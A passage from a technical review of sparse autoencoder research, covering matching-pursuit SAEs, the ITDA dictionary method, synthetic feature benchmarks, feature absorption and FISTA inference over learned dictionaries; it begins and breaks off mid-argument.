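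More generally, matching pursuit recovers the exact code over a conditionally orthogonal dictionary if at most one concept is active on each level and the coefficients are positive. An inactive atom then overlaps with only one active atom, the one on its own level, and has a lower inner product with the input than that atom does. The first atom picked is therefore active. Subtracting its contribution does not affect the other levels, so the same reasoning applies at every later step.

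This no longer holds when two concepts on the same level are active. If an image contains a dog and a cat, both at strength 1, each atom's inner product is 1.6. The search selects one atom at 1.6 and the other at 0.64, and the signed version cannot correct this afterwards.

A trained encoder can also do better than the one in the example. Its row for "dog" can be orthogonal to "cat", so that "cat" adds nothing to the "dog" activation. The encoder can do this for every pair of features only if the atoms are linearly independent, which requires no more atoms than dimensions. The argument against one-pass encoders therefore depends on superposition as well as hierarchy.

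The developers also argue that MP-SAE can find features that are not linearly accessible, meaning that no single linear map can read them off the activation. Each step applies a linear operation to the residual, but the residual depends on which atoms the search has already picked. If it picks d₁ first and d₂ second, the second coefficient is (d₂ − cd₁)ᵀx, so d₂'s latent reads a direction that depends on the earlier pick, whereas an ordinary latent always reads the same direction. Conditional orthogonality requires c to be zero for a parent and its child, so removing the parent doesn't change the child's coefficient. The nonlinearity therefore matters for overlapping concepts within a level, but not for the step from parent to child.

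### Twenty concepts in a tree

To test whether SAEs can learn such a dictionary, *From Flat to Hierarchical* adapts a synthetic benchmark from the work on Matryoshka SAEs. The benchmark has 20 concepts. Eleven are top-level, and three of those have three children each. Exactly one top-level concept is active on each input. If it has children, one of them is also active with probability 0.6, so the average L0 is 1.36. Active concepts have strengths around 1.5. The correlation between siblings varies from 0 to 0.9 across experiments, while the levels stay orthogonal. Results are medians over ten runs.

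They compared the MP-SAE with a ReLU SAE, a Matryoshka SAE, and a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch.

| Sibling correlation | MP-SAE | ReLU and BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | exact recovery | feature absorption | sometimes avoids absorption, but siblings become negatively correlated |
| 0.3 | exact recovery | absorption, sibling overlap partly recovered | inconsistent, overlap not reliably recovered |
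| 0.6 | levels mostly separate, overlap partly recovered | overlap partly recovered | overlap not recovered |
| 0.9 | degraded, keeps levels apart at the expense of overlap | degraded, some overlap among children recovered | degraded |

At the two lower correlations, the MP-SAE recovered both the atoms and the codes. With uncorrelated siblings, the ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs usually activated the right latents, but their child atoms absorbed part of the parent's direction, so these SAEs underestimated the parent whenever a child was active. This is milder than the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in language models, where the general latent did not activate.

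This is the developers' best evidence that MP-SAEs can learn more faithful features, because it compares the learned atoms with known ones. But the data suit matching pursuit unusually well, because at most one concept is active per level, so the search cannot pick a wrong atom if it has the true dictionary.

The benchmark also has no superposition, since its 20 concepts occupy 20 dimensions. The atoms are linearly independent, so an encoder could compute every code exactly by multiplying by the inverse of D. The ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs must therefore have failed because of their training objectives, not because a one-pass encoder is too weak for the task.

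The MP-SAE was also trained without an L0 target. It could use as many atoms as it needed to make the residual small, while all the other SAEs had to reach an average L0 of 1.36. Absorption reduces the number of active latents, so the lack of a target may have removed some of the incentive for it. Training an MP-SAE with a fixed number of steps would show how much of its advantage comes from the search itself. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* later found that MP-SAEs trained on language models are very susceptible to absorption.

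### Handwritten digits

Costa and colleagues trained MP-SAEs and four kinds of one-pass SAE directly on MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, so the atoms can be viewed as images. With 1,000 atoms, the MP-SAE reconstructed the digits better than the others at every L0 tested. With 10 active atoms per image, it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the other SAEs leveled off. This is probably because a larger dictionary contains more overlapping atoms, which a search can handle better than a one-pass encoder.

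The MP-SAE's most frequently used atoms looked like pen strokes, while the atoms with the highest average activation looked like idealized digits. The search tended to pick the digit atoms first and then add strokes. For one image of a zero with an extra stroke inside it, two atoms were enough to reproduce the overall shape, and the rest refined the outline. The TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs built the same digit mostly out of strokes. The ReLU SAE, which had learned mainly whole digits, missed the inner stroke.

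Costa and colleagues see a hint of hierarchy in this order from coarse to fine. Part of the order is built into matching pursuit, which always picks the atom that removes the most error and so tends to put large contributions first. The MP-SAE did, however, learn a dictionary that contains both whole digits and strokes. Whether that makes its codes easier to interpret is a matter of taste on MNIST. "A typical zero, plus a stroke here" is a natural description, but a stroke picked late in the search may correct the prototype rather than represent something the writer drew.

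### Vision models

The largest experiments used the final-layer activations of the vision models SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT. Training ran for 50 epochs on about 1.3 million ImageNet images. For DINOv2, that comes to about 17 billion activations by the calculation in the paper's appendix, although the main text gives 25 billion. Each dictionary had 25 times as many atoms as the activations had dimensions.

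*From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that the MP-SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs at comparable L0 on all four models. It plots these results as curves, with one trained SAE per setting, so it gives no estimate of the variation between runs. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since the result was consistent across models.

An MP-SAE differs from a TopK SAE in both its search and its dictionary, so the comparison does not separate their effects. Smith's 2024 experiments had already shown that a search can improve reconstruction with an existing dictionary. The comparison lacks a test of matching pursuit over the TopK SAE's atoms. If that reconstructed as well as the MP-SAE, training through the search would have added nothing to reconstruction.

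The MP-SAE's developers suggest that its better reconstructions may capture part of the nonlinear error that gradient pursuit barely changed in Engels and colleagues' test, though they call this evidence indirect. A dictionary trained with matching pursuit might do better, but testing this would require splitting the MP-SAE's error into its linear and nonlinear parts.

The developers used the Babel function to measure how the learned atoms relate to one another. For a number r, it is the largest possible sum of the absolute values of one atom's dot products with r others. In the three-atom example, it is 0.8 for r = 1 and 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 for r = 2. Low values mean that no atom is close to being a combination of a few others.

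MP-SAE dictionaries had higher Babel values than those of ordinary SAEs, so their atoms overlapped more. But the atoms MP-SAEs used together for an input had lower values than those ordinary encoders used together. The developers take this as a sign of conditional orthogonality. However, matching pursuit would tend to produce the same pattern on data without any hierarchy, since greedy searches usually pass over atoms similar to those they have already picked, as Smith had noticed. The overlap in the whole dictionary can be explained similarly, because two near-duplicates do no harm if the search never uses both, whereas a one-pass encoder might activate both and count the same direction twice.

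Effective rank is another measure, which describes how varied the combinations of active latents are. It is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of ZᵀZ, where each row of Z is the code of one input and the eigenvalues are scaled to sum to one. On the vision models, effective rank kept growing with L0 for the MP-SAE but soon leveled off for ordinary SAEs. The developers interpreted the continued growth as the discovery of additional structure. But codes with randomly chosen atoms would also have a high effective rank, so a high value does not show whether the variety is meaningful or just noise.

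On the small language model, the MP-SAE's effective rank rose and then fell. The developers call these language results preliminary. The codes were hardly sparse, because the SAEs used 100 latents to reconstruct activations with at most about 144 dimensions. This limit follows from the model's size, as it has four layers and about a million parameters, and a standard transformer layer of width n has about 12n² weights.

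### Images and captions

CLIP and similar models map images and captions into the same space, so a photograph of a zebra lies near the phrase "a zebra in the savannah". SAEs trained on this space tend to learn separate latents for images and captions, even when the content is the same. *From Flat to Hierarchical* tests whether MP-SAEs learn shared latents instead, using four of these image-caption models and the COCO collection of about 100,000 images and 500,000 captions. All the SAEs used five latents per input.

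Each latent gets a modality score, which is its average activation on images divided by the sum of its average activations on images and captions. A latent with a score near 1 responds to images, one near 0 responds to text, and one near 0.5 responds to both about equally. Most latents of ordinary SAEs scored near 0 or 1. The MP-SAE's scores were spread much more evenly, with many in the middle. The developers hypothesize that the first steps remove what is specific to images or to text, leaving a residual that represents shared content.

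This result is more relevant to interpretability than the reconstruction curves are, because a single latent for "zebra" that works for both pictures and words would be more useful than two separate ones. But the score uses averages over all images and all captions, and a latent can be equally active on both without meaning the same thing in each. If the later steps mostly picked atoms to correct small errors, those atoms might also score near 0.5. COCO allows a stricter test because every caption belongs to an image. A latent for shared content should be active on both an image and its own caption more often than on both an image and a random caption.

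A simple control would be to subtract each group's mean before training. If image and text activations differ mainly by a constant offset, ordinary SAEs might then learn shared latents as well.

The developers say they designed MP-SAE to test what one can find by assuming a particular structure, not to build a better SAE. They expect it to suit flat or strongly entangled features less well. None of their experiments on real models tests whether people or a language model can describe what the latents represent.

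### A dictionary made of activations

An MP-SAE makes training more expensive. Leask and colleagues used matching pursuit to make it cheaper. Their method, ITDA, starts with a small dictionary of common activations and goes through the training data once:

1. Compute a code for the activation x by matching pursuit over the current dictionary, with a fixed number of atoms.
2. Compute the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².
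3. If the error exceeds a threshold τ, scale x to length one and add it to the dictionary.

Atoms don't change once they are in the dictionary, though one step removes duplicates. A lower threshold τ lets more activations into the dictionary, so τ determines its size. The published pseudocode uses orthogonal matching pursuit in the first step, while the text describes plain matching pursuit. Both versions compare absolute values when choosing atoms, so ITDA coefficients can be negative.

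Each atom is the activation of a particular token in a particular text, and it is labeled with that token and text. A code therefore describes an activation by its resemblance to others. Leask and colleagues give an example from layer 40 of Llama-3.1 70B, a large open language model, for the phrase "obtaining information on" in a patent for a camera system. The atom with the largest coefficient, 4.2, comes from a text about electronic imaging and seems to match the subject. Another atom, with a coefficient of 2.0, seems to match the wording. It comes from a text by someone who had tried to gather "as much information on how painful labor might actually be" as possible. Under the superposition hypothesis, each activation is itself a sum of several features, so an atom's label does not show which of them matters.

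### ITDA's cost and accuracy

Leask and colleagues say that training an ITDA takes about 1% of the time and data needed for an SAE. The figure for data is plausible, since their ITDAs reached their best performance after 1.2 million tokens, while the SAEs had trained on hundreds of millions. The saving in time was smaller on GPT-2 Small, where an ITDA took 8 minutes on average and an SAE took two to eight hours on similar hardware. That is 15 to 60 times faster, rather than the 100 times implied by the 1% figure. The saving also applies only to training, since encoding a new activation still takes a full search.

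The measure of reconstruction was loss recovered. On two small Pythia models, ITDAs generally did better than ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, they did much worse than the available SAEs. Since the ITDAs had already stopped improving, more data would probably not have closed the gap, though a larger dictionary might have narrowed it.

ITDA's atoms are no more refined than raw activations, but matching pursuit over them still reconstructed activations better than SAEs that had learned their atoms from far more data. Matching pursuit can therefore reach the accuracy of an early SAE without a dictionary of separate features, so a good reconstruction score isn't enough evidence that a dictionary has them.

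Leask and colleagues measured interpretability with the automated scoring and sparse probing tests of *SAEBench*. In their introduction, they describe the automated scores of ITDAs as comparable to those of SAEs, but they conclude that ITDAs do worse on interpretability tasks than recent designs such as TopK, and often about as well as ReLU SAEs. They advise strong caution with all these scores. Sparse probing selects latents by their average activation, which is hard to compare between SAEs and a method with negative coefficients, and the usefulness of automated scoring is disputed.

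ITDA takes little compute to train, so Leask and colleagues could apply it to the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1, when open SAEs covered models of up to 27 billion parameters. They trained on a single consumer GPU, which did not have to run Llama because they had already collected the roughly one million activations they used. The dictionary for layer 40 of the 70-billion-parameter model had 17,939 atoms, so under 2% of the activations had been added to it.

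Leask and colleagues examined this dictionary on 10,000 prompts and present three latents, which they say they cherry-picked. One responds to the token "How", another to words of surprise, and the third to offers of help with homework. The second is labelled with the token "surprising", which fits. The third is labelled with an ordinary function word from an advertisement for homework help, so the token alone would have been misleading. Small coefficients, positive or negative, were hard to interpret for all three. They did not measure reconstruction or run *SAEBench* on either Llama model because collecting enough activations would have cost too much. The Llama work therefore shows that such dictionaries can be built for very large models, but gives little evidence of how good they are.

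Because the labels refer to texts, ITDA can also compare models whose activations have nothing in common. It builds a dictionary for each model from the same data, then divides the number of labels the dictionaries share by the number of distinct labels across both. Leask and colleagues tested this on five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small and five of GPT-2 Medium. The task was to match each layer in one copy to the same layer in another. ITDA was right 88% of the time for the small model and 89% for the medium one. The next best method, which compares activations by their similarity to a fixed set of examples, scored 87% and 78%.

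## December 2025 to February 2026: matching-pursuit autoencoders put to the test

The MP-SAE's developers had tested it mainly on vision models and called their language-model results preliminary. In December 2025 David Chanin, who led the work on feature absorption, trained MP-SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with two established designs. The MP-SAEs reconstructed activations best but did worst on sparse probing and absorption. In February 2026 Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso found a similar pattern on synthetic data, where they could compare the learned atoms with the true features.

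Both tests concern dictionaries trained with matching pursuit, whereas Smith in 2024 replaced only the encoder of an ordinary SAE. They are therefore only indirect evidence about ITO.

### Three MP-SAEs for Gemma-2-2B

Chanin used 300 million tokens of text, activations from layer 12 and dictionaries of about 32,000 atoms. In two of the MP-SAEs, the search stopped when the residual was small enough, when it picked an atom it had already used, or when it reached a maximum number of steps. In the third, the search always ran for 85 steps.

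| MP-SAE | Stops at a residual length of | Maximum steps | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower L0 | 50 | 300 | about 85 |
| Higher L0 | 30 | 400 | about 265 |
| Fixed length | no threshold | 85 | 85 |

For comparison, Chanin trained a BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE at each L0, with the same data, width and number of tokens.

An ordinary SAE took about 2 hours to train on one Nvidia H100 GPU, and an MP-SAE took about 24. Without a step limit or an error threshold, training could easily take more than 100 hours. The version with a fixed number of steps trained over three times faster than the other MP-SAEs and reconstructed activations slightly better, so Chanin saw no reason to prefer a variable number.

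The speed-up is close to the ratio of the step limits. A GPU encodes a batch of tokens together, so each batch probably takes as long as its slowest token. The lower-L0 MP-SAE used about 85 atoms on average, but if nearly every batch contains a token that needs all 300 steps, it runs about 3.5 times as many steps (300/85) as the fixed-length version.

Even the fixed-length version repeats the encoder's large multiplication 85 times, yet it seems to have taken no more than about four times as long to train as an ordinary SAE. The encoder probably takes up only a small part of an ordinary SAE's training time. Producing a layer 12 activation requires running about half of Gemma, which takes over a billion multiply-adds per token, while the encoder takes 75 million.

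### Better reconstruction, worse latents

At both L0 values, the MP-SAEs explained more variance than the BatchTopK SAEs, and the Matryoshka SAEs explained the least. But when Chanin tested how well the latents detect known concepts on a suite of more than a hundred labelled datasets, every MP-SAE scored clearly below the ordinary SAEs, both with one latent per concept and with 16. A classifier with 16 latents can still detect a concept that the dictionary has split into several narrower ones, so splitting alone is unlikely to explain the lower scores.

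The MP-SAEs also scored much worse on the absorption test in *SAEBench*. Their developers had argued that matching pursuit suits hierarchies of concepts, which is where absorption occurs, so Chanin had hoped for the opposite result. The Matryoshka SAEs did best, as expected, since they are designed to prevent absorption.

Chanin suggests that the good reconstruction and the bad absorption have the same cause. Absorption lets the autoencoder use one fewer active latent, so an encoder that exploits it better will have a lower error at the same L0.

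Chanin cautioned that the analysis was not rigorous. It covered one layer of one model, with a single MP-SAE per configuration, and did not examine what the latents represent. Chanin advised against MP-SAEs as a first choice for interpreting language models, but considered them promising for research on new SAE designs, perhaps in combination with Matryoshka training.

The probing result is still unlikely to be measurement noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) later audited the tests in *SAEBench* and found this probing suite the most reliable. Scores varied so little across repeated runs on one fixed SAE that, with one latent per concept, an accuracy difference of 0.004 was enough to tell two SAEs apart. This threshold does not account for differences between training runs, which Chanin's Gemma experiment could not measure.

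The audit also compared probing scores with the ground truth on synthetic data for 35 SAEs, seven of them MP-SAEs. The best single latent's accuracy at detecting a feature had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the MCC of the atoms, so a low probing score is some evidence of a worse dictionary.

Two other *SAEBench* tests were too slow to run on the MP-SAEs because they require encoding many activations. Both remove selected latents and measure the effect on classifiers. Omitting them matters little, since the audit found both unreliable. One had almost no correlation with MCC at its standard setting, and the other scored several trained SAEs higher than a perfect SAE.

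### Shortened atoms

In the Gemma experiment, Chanin started all atoms at length one but, following the developers' own code, let their lengths change during training. The atoms became shorter in the MP-SAEs with lower L0. Chanin could not tell whether this was a degenerate way to reduce the error or a sensible protection against superposition noise.

A calculation with two similar features shows how it could help. If an atom has length s, each step removes a fraction s² of the residual's component along it. In the earlier example with both "dog" and "cat" present, the search assigns 1.6 and 0.64 to atoms of length one, which leaves a squared error of 0.23. With atoms of length 0.9, it assigns 1.30 and 0.67, and the error falls to 0.08. The shorter atoms leave more of the activation for the second step, which partly offsets the greedy search's tendency to give too much to the first atom.

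With this compensation, a single step leaves 19% of a feature's strength unexplained when only one of the two features is present. Short atoms therefore help only if overlapping features are often active together, or if the search often attributes the effects of several other atoms to one atom. The change in length is consistent with either explanation.

### A benchmark with known features

On Gemma, nobody can check whether an atom matches a feature that the model uses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, therefore built a generator of synthetic activations that is much larger and more varied than earlier ones. Their standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It generates each activation in four steps:

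1. Draw one normally distributed number per feature, with some correlation between features. A feature is active if its number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds aim for frequencies between 40% of inputs for the most common feature and 0.05% for the rarest.
2. Draw a strength for each active feature, around 5 for common features and 4 for rare ones.
3. Apply a hierarchy. There are 128 trees, in which every parent has four children, down to three levels below the root. A child can be active only if its parent is, at most one child of each parent can be active, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.
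4. Multiply each feature's direction by its strength, add up the results and add a constant offset.

The trees contain 10,880 of the features, and the rest are outside any hierarchy. On average, 34 features are active at once.

The directions are close to random. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure superposition by taking each feature's largest absolute dot product with any other feature and averaging over all features, which gives about 0.15. For N random directions in n dimensions, this average is roughly √(2 ln N / n), so it depends much more on the dimension than on the number of features. A billion random directions in 2,000 dimensions would overlap about as much. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this level of overlap a reasonable baseline for a model such as Gemma-2-2B, although nobody knows how many features Gemma has.

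They trained five kinds of SAE on 200 million of these activations: MP-SAEs with a fixed number of steps, BatchTopK, Matryoshka, JumpReLU and ordinary L1-trained SAEs. The dictionaries had 4,096 atoms, a quarter of the number of features, because an SAE for a real language model probably also has fewer atoms than the model has features. They varied L0 from 15 to 45 and trained five SAEs at each value.

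They measured variance explained, the MCC of the atoms, and an F1 score that treats each latent as a detector of the feature its atom most resembles. The F1 score therefore evaluates the codes as well as the dictionary.

MP-SAEs explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1 scores. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 scores despite poor reconstruction. For most designs, the five training runs differed too little to see on the plots, so chance does not explain the pattern. The pattern also persisted when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deepened the hierarchy, with two children per parent and six levels below the root.

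No design came close to recovering the features perfectly. The best F1, from a Matryoshka SAE, was about 0.88, whereas logistic regression trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974 over the 4,096 most common features. The MCC of the trained SAEs in the audit's panel ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

One clear advantage of the MP-SAEs was that every atom remained in use in all settings, without the extra loss term that BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs need to revive inactive latents. The same was true on Gemma. But the search can use an atom regularly even if the atom doesn't correspond to a feature, and these results suggest that this was the case for many atoms.

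### Fitting the superposition noise

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso next varied the amount of superposition by changing the activation dimension from 1,536 down to 256 while keeping the number of features the same. They trained all the SAEs at an L0 of 25. With fewer dimensions the features overlap more, which should make every input harder to decompose. As expected, variance explained fell for the other designs, but it rose for the MP-SAE even though its MCC and F1 fell.

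Their explanation is that a flexible encoder lowers its error by fitting superposition noise. When many features are active, their sum can happen to point partly along the atom of an absent feature. A search can select that atom, subtract it, and then select further atoms to correct the mistake. In the three-atom example, matching pursuit made this kind of error at its first step, when it picked d₃ because d₃ overlaps with both features that were present.

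The rise in variance explained makes sense because a smaller space is easier to cover. By a rough estimate, 25 steps of matching pursuit over 4,096 random directions would explain about a quarter of the variance of unstructured activations in 768 dimensions and more than half in 256, even though none of those directions correspond to features. A search can therefore reconstruct activations better in fewer dimensions while recovering the features less well. A one-pass encoder is less able to exploit chance overlaps, because it sets all its coefficients at once and cannot use later atoms to correct earlier ones.

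Wrong choices also harm the dictionary. Training reduces the remaining error by adjusting every atom the search selected. If an atom's feature is absent from the input, the adjustment pulls the atom toward whatever combination of other features it was helping to fit. This would explain why the MCC worsens as well as the F1.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the effect overfitting, but it comes from the training objective, which rewards codes that use the wrong features. In the usual kind of overfitting, a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Here the generator can produce any number of new activations, and the MP-SAE's good reconstruction does not depend on having been trained on particular ones.

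They suggest this may be why simple encoders have been so hard to beat in practice, even though O'Neill and colleagues proved that such encoders cannot be exact. A weak encoder makes its own errors but is less able to exploit coincidences. This goes beyond the 2023 worry about features that the network doesn't use, because the search returns features that are not present at all.

The evidence for the mechanism is that reconstruction and recovery diverge as superposition grows. This does not show whether the search or the learned dictionary is at fault. One could test this by running matching pursuit over the true feature directions and counting how often it selects absent features. If it rarely selected them, the fault would lie in how the MP-SAE learns its atoms. The small dictionaries also complicate the result, because three quarters of the features have no atom of their own. When one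 of these features is active, even a perfect search can reconstruct it only with atoms that belong to other features.

### How sequential selection can produce absorption

Superposition noise cannot fully explain absorption, because absorption also occurs among orthogonal features. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, a theoretical paper from 2026, traces several failures of SAEs to the goal of sparse reconstruction itself, regardless of the encoder or the amount of data. In its model, each active feature contributes a positive multiple of a fixed direction. Some failures, such as merging two features into one latent, follow directly from the objective. Absorption arises from selecting directions in sequence, because each selection changes the residual and therefore which direction is most useful to select next.

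The theory covers sparse reconstruction in general, but the effect is easy to follow in matching pursuit, which goes through such a sequence for every input. In a simple example, a general feature, "starts with S", has direction (1, 0), and a specific one, the word "short", has direction (0, 1). The specific feature never occurs without the general one, so an input that contains it is x = (1, 1). Suppose the general atom is correct but the specific atom is tilted toward it by an angle θ, so it equals (sin θ, cos θ).

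The general atom's inner product with x is 1, and the specific atom's is sin θ + cos θ, which is larger for any angle between 0° and 90°. The search therefore picks the specific atom first. After it has also subtracted the general atom, the squared error is

sin²θ (cos θ − sin θ)²

This is zero at θ = 0°, where both atoms are correct, and again at θ = 45°. At 45°, the specific atom is (0.71, 0.71) and reproduces x on its own. The residual is then zero, so absorption is complete, meaning that the general latent does not activate even though the word starts with S.

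The error peaks at 0.043 between these two solutions, at 22.5°. Gradient descent on this input moves the specific atom to the correct direction if it starts below 22.5° and to the absorbed direction if it starts above. This dependence on the starting point fits the paper's finding that different random seeds can lead to different solutions.

If the limit on atoms is so tight that the search may take only one step, every starting angle up to 45° leads to absorption, because the error in that range is 1 − sin 2θ, which falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the angle grows. Real codes lie between the extremes, since the search has many steps but usually more features to account for, and any step that absorption saves can go to another feature. *C2R* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary SAEs with a lemma stating that, at equal reconstruction quality, both an L1 penalty and a TopK limit favor absorption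 over the correct, orthogonal decomposition.

The developers' experiment on 20 concepts in a tree had no such limit, which could explain why the MP-SAE avoided absorption there but not on Gemma. But BatchTopK SAEs have a limit too, so the limit alone does not explain why MP-SAEs absorb more than they do. A plausible explanation is that an ordinary encoder computes the general latent's value from the activation itself, where the general feature is still present, and can leave the latent partly active. Matching pursuit computes the value from the residual, after subtracting the specific atom has removed the general feature's contribution. Neither Chanin's experiment nor the theoretical paper tests this explanation.

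The same paper distinguishes recovering a feature's direction from recovering the inputs on which it is active, and finds that success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. In the example, the general atom has exactly the right direction even when its latent misses every occurrence of "short". The atoms could therefore have a high MCC despite such misses. On *SynthSAEBench*, however, MP-SAEs did poorly at both.

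### Whether the absorption score suits a search

Chanin wondered whether something about MP-SAEs might invalidate the *SAEBench* absorption score, but couldn't think what, and asked readers to point out any error. Superposition noise is one possibility. The test looks for words on which the general latent is inactive while other latents supply its direction. In a matching-pursuit code, that direction could come from an unrelated atom rather than one for a more specific concept. If the unrelated atom overlaps with "starts with S" by chance and the search picks it early, it might use up enough of the residual to keep the general latent inactive.

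Either way, detection fails, and someone who relies on the latent to find words that start with S will miss this one. The remedy depends on the cause. If the specific atoms really lean toward the general direction, the problem is in the dictionary and better inference will not help. If chance overlaps are responsible, another search over the same atoms might activate the general latent again. Encoding the same words with FISTA over the MP-SAE's dictionary would help distinguish the two causes.

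The 2026 audit doesn't settle the question because it left out the absorption score, which is meant to diagnose one particular failure, not to measure overall quality. MP-SAEs also did worse on sparse probing, which involves no hierarchy of latents, and on the *SynthSAEBench* scores, which use the true features, so the case against them doesn't depend on the absorption score.

### Tuning and independence

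New designs often do badly in their first outside test because nobody yet knows how to train them well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted several settings of the JumpReLU SAE to the synthetic data and gave the Matryoshka SAE an improved method for reviving inactive latents, but they describe no special adjustments for the MP-SAE. Training on Gemma lasted 300 million tokens, which is short by current standards, and the compute required discouraged both longer runs and a search for better settings.

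Rankings on this benchmark can depend heavily on training settings. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), another team trained four one-pass designs on *SynthSAEBench* with settings taken from its own experiments and got a very different ranking. With 100 active latents, the average similarity between true features and their closest atoms was 0.825 for TopK SAEs and only 0.375 for Matryoshka SAEs. This measure differs slightly from MCC, and 100 latents is far more than the 34 features that are typically active, but the order was the same with 20 latents, at 0.644 to 0.309. Matryoshka SAEs dropped from first place to last, so the MP-SAE's rank might also change under different settings.

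But poor tuning would normally hurt reconstruction too, since training optimizes reconstruction, and the MP-SAEs reconstructed best in both tests. Better tuning might therefore lower their reconstruction error further without improving the latents, unless it changed the training objective, for example by penalizing similar atoms.

The two tests are also less independent than they seem. Chanin was involved in both, and both used the implementation in SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs, so a mistake in that code could have affected both results. However, the fixed-length version on Gemma follows the same procedure as an implementation in another library, and its latents were no better.

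### Whether linear data favor one-pass encoders

*SynthSAEBench* builds every activation as a sum of fixed directions. Logistic regression detects the common features almost perfectly, using only a weighted sum and a threshold for each. A one-pass encoder has the same form, so in principle it could do nearly as well. On such data, search can improve little on a good encoder, and the benchmark can't measure how much search might help where linear detection fails.

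The hierarchy doesn't suit the MP-SAE either. Siblings exclude one another, as in the developers' benchmark, and parents are nearly orthogonal to their children, but dozens of features from different trees can be active together. The guarantee that matching pursuit finds the right code assumes at most one active concept per level, so it doesn't apply here. Language-model activations probably resemble this crowded case more than the developers' tree, in which at most two concepts were active at a time. Real features may also not be fixed directions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend their benchmark as a supplement to tests on real models.

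An advantage for one-pass encoders would explain why MP-SAEs don't outperform them, but not why MP-SAEs do clearly worse. The Gemma results, which involve no synthetic data, point the same way. Some methods that optimize each code separately also do well on linear data. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) used FISTA to train dictionaries on 768-dimensional synthetic activations made from 3,072 to 12,288 features, with about 60 active at a time. They recovered the atoms and codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those where existing SAEs failed. On *SynthSAEBench*, the iterative method of Vafaii and colleagues kept a higher MCC than the SAEs they compared it with as superposition increased.

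Greedy selection, rather than search itself, may therefore cause the problems with MP-SAEs, since FISTA can undo an early mistake. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of greedy selection, because Choi and colleagues also refitted the coefficients without the L1 penalty and penalized similarity between atoms that are active together. Their features also occurred independently, without the hierarchy that leads to absorption.

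## 2026: whether the dictionary limits what better inference can do

The tests of MP-SAEs did not show whether the search or the dictionary was at fault. In March 2026 Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs and changed only how they computed the codes. On synthetic data, FISTA over an SAE's dictionary recovered the true features hardly better than the SAE's own encoder, while FISTA over the true dictionary recovered them almost perfectly. They concluded that SAEs fail mainly because of their dictionaries. Another paper from 2026 reports that better inference over a trained SAE's dictionary does improve the codes on real language models. The two results conflict less than they seem, because the gain from better inference depends on how good the dictionary's atoms already are.

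### New combinations of familiar features

Each synthetic activation is a sum of k features, usually ten, with strengths between 0 and 1 and no noise. The features have random directions, and their total number, m, ranges from 50 to 10,000. With 100 features, the activations have 47 dimensions, or about 2k ln(m/k). This is roughly where FISTA begins to recover the codes reliably if it has the true dictionary.

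The test data contain combinations of features that never occur in training, although each feature does. In training, the first feature occurs only with features from the first half of the list, and in the test data it occurs only with features from the second half. Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured the MCC of the codes and also trained a classifier on them to predict whether the first feature's strength was above 0.5.

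They illustrate the difficulty with three features in a plane. The training inputs combine features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3, and the test inputs combine features 1 and 3. A linear classifier that detects a strong feature 1 in the training data needs a boundary parallel to feature 2's direction, because adding more of feature 2 must not change the answer. For the test inputs, the boundary would have to be parallel to feature 3's direction, and one straight line cannot be parallel to both.

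An encoder can fail on the same inputs for another reason. Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave an SAE's encoder an extra layer of 256 units, and it then recovered the familiar combinations almost perfectly. But it treated the new combination as a familiar one and activated the wrong latents. An encoder's errors can therefore be tiny on data like its training data and large on other data. O'Neill and colleagues had also tried more expressive encoders, but tested them only on familiar combinations. FISTA doesn't depend on which combinations an encoder was trained on, since it computes the latents from the activation and the dictionary alone.

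### Three codes over one dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained SAEs with ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and matching-pursuit encoders. For each test input, they computed three codes over the SAE's dictionary:

1. the encoder's own code;
2. the code that FISTA finds when it starts from zero;
3. the code that FISTA finds when it starts from the encoder's code.

FISTA over the true dictionary served as an upper bound. It scored an MCC of at least 0.95 at every size, and the classifier trained on its codes was about 97% accurate on new combinations. The paper's conclusion gives a lower minimum, 0.83, for the same method. The two figures may refer to different test data, since the first accompanies results on familiar combinations and the second describes recovery on new ones. Both are far above the SAEs' scores.

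Over the SAEs' dictionaries, all three codes scored between about 0.15 and 0.4, and FISTA did not consistently improve the classifier either. The third code is not really a separate test, because the L1-penalized loss is convex and FISTA should reach the same minimum wherever it starts. After 100 iterations the two FISTA codes had the same MCC, so FISTA probably did not stop too early.

FISTA might still have done badly because of its penalty weight, λ, which was 0.1 in these experiments, while the SAEs had trained with 0.0001. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore repeated the test with values of λ from 0.001 to 2. With 5,000 features and λ around 0.5, FISTA raised the MCC of ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs from about 0.25 to as much as 0.4, which they call a modest improvement. This closes about a fifth of the gap to the 0.95 that FISTA reached with the true dictionary, so most of the failure remains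 unexplained. Their appendix describes the gains inconsistently. One passage reports no meaningful improvement from FISTA, which understates this result, and another describes consistent improvements, especially on new combinations.

### Why a search cannot repair wrong atoms

Suppose the true features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE has learned the atoms

a₁ = (0.8, 0.6), a₂ = (−0.6, 0.8)

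which are the true directions turned by about 37 degrees. If the features are present at strengths z₁ and z₂, the only code that reproduces the activation exactly is

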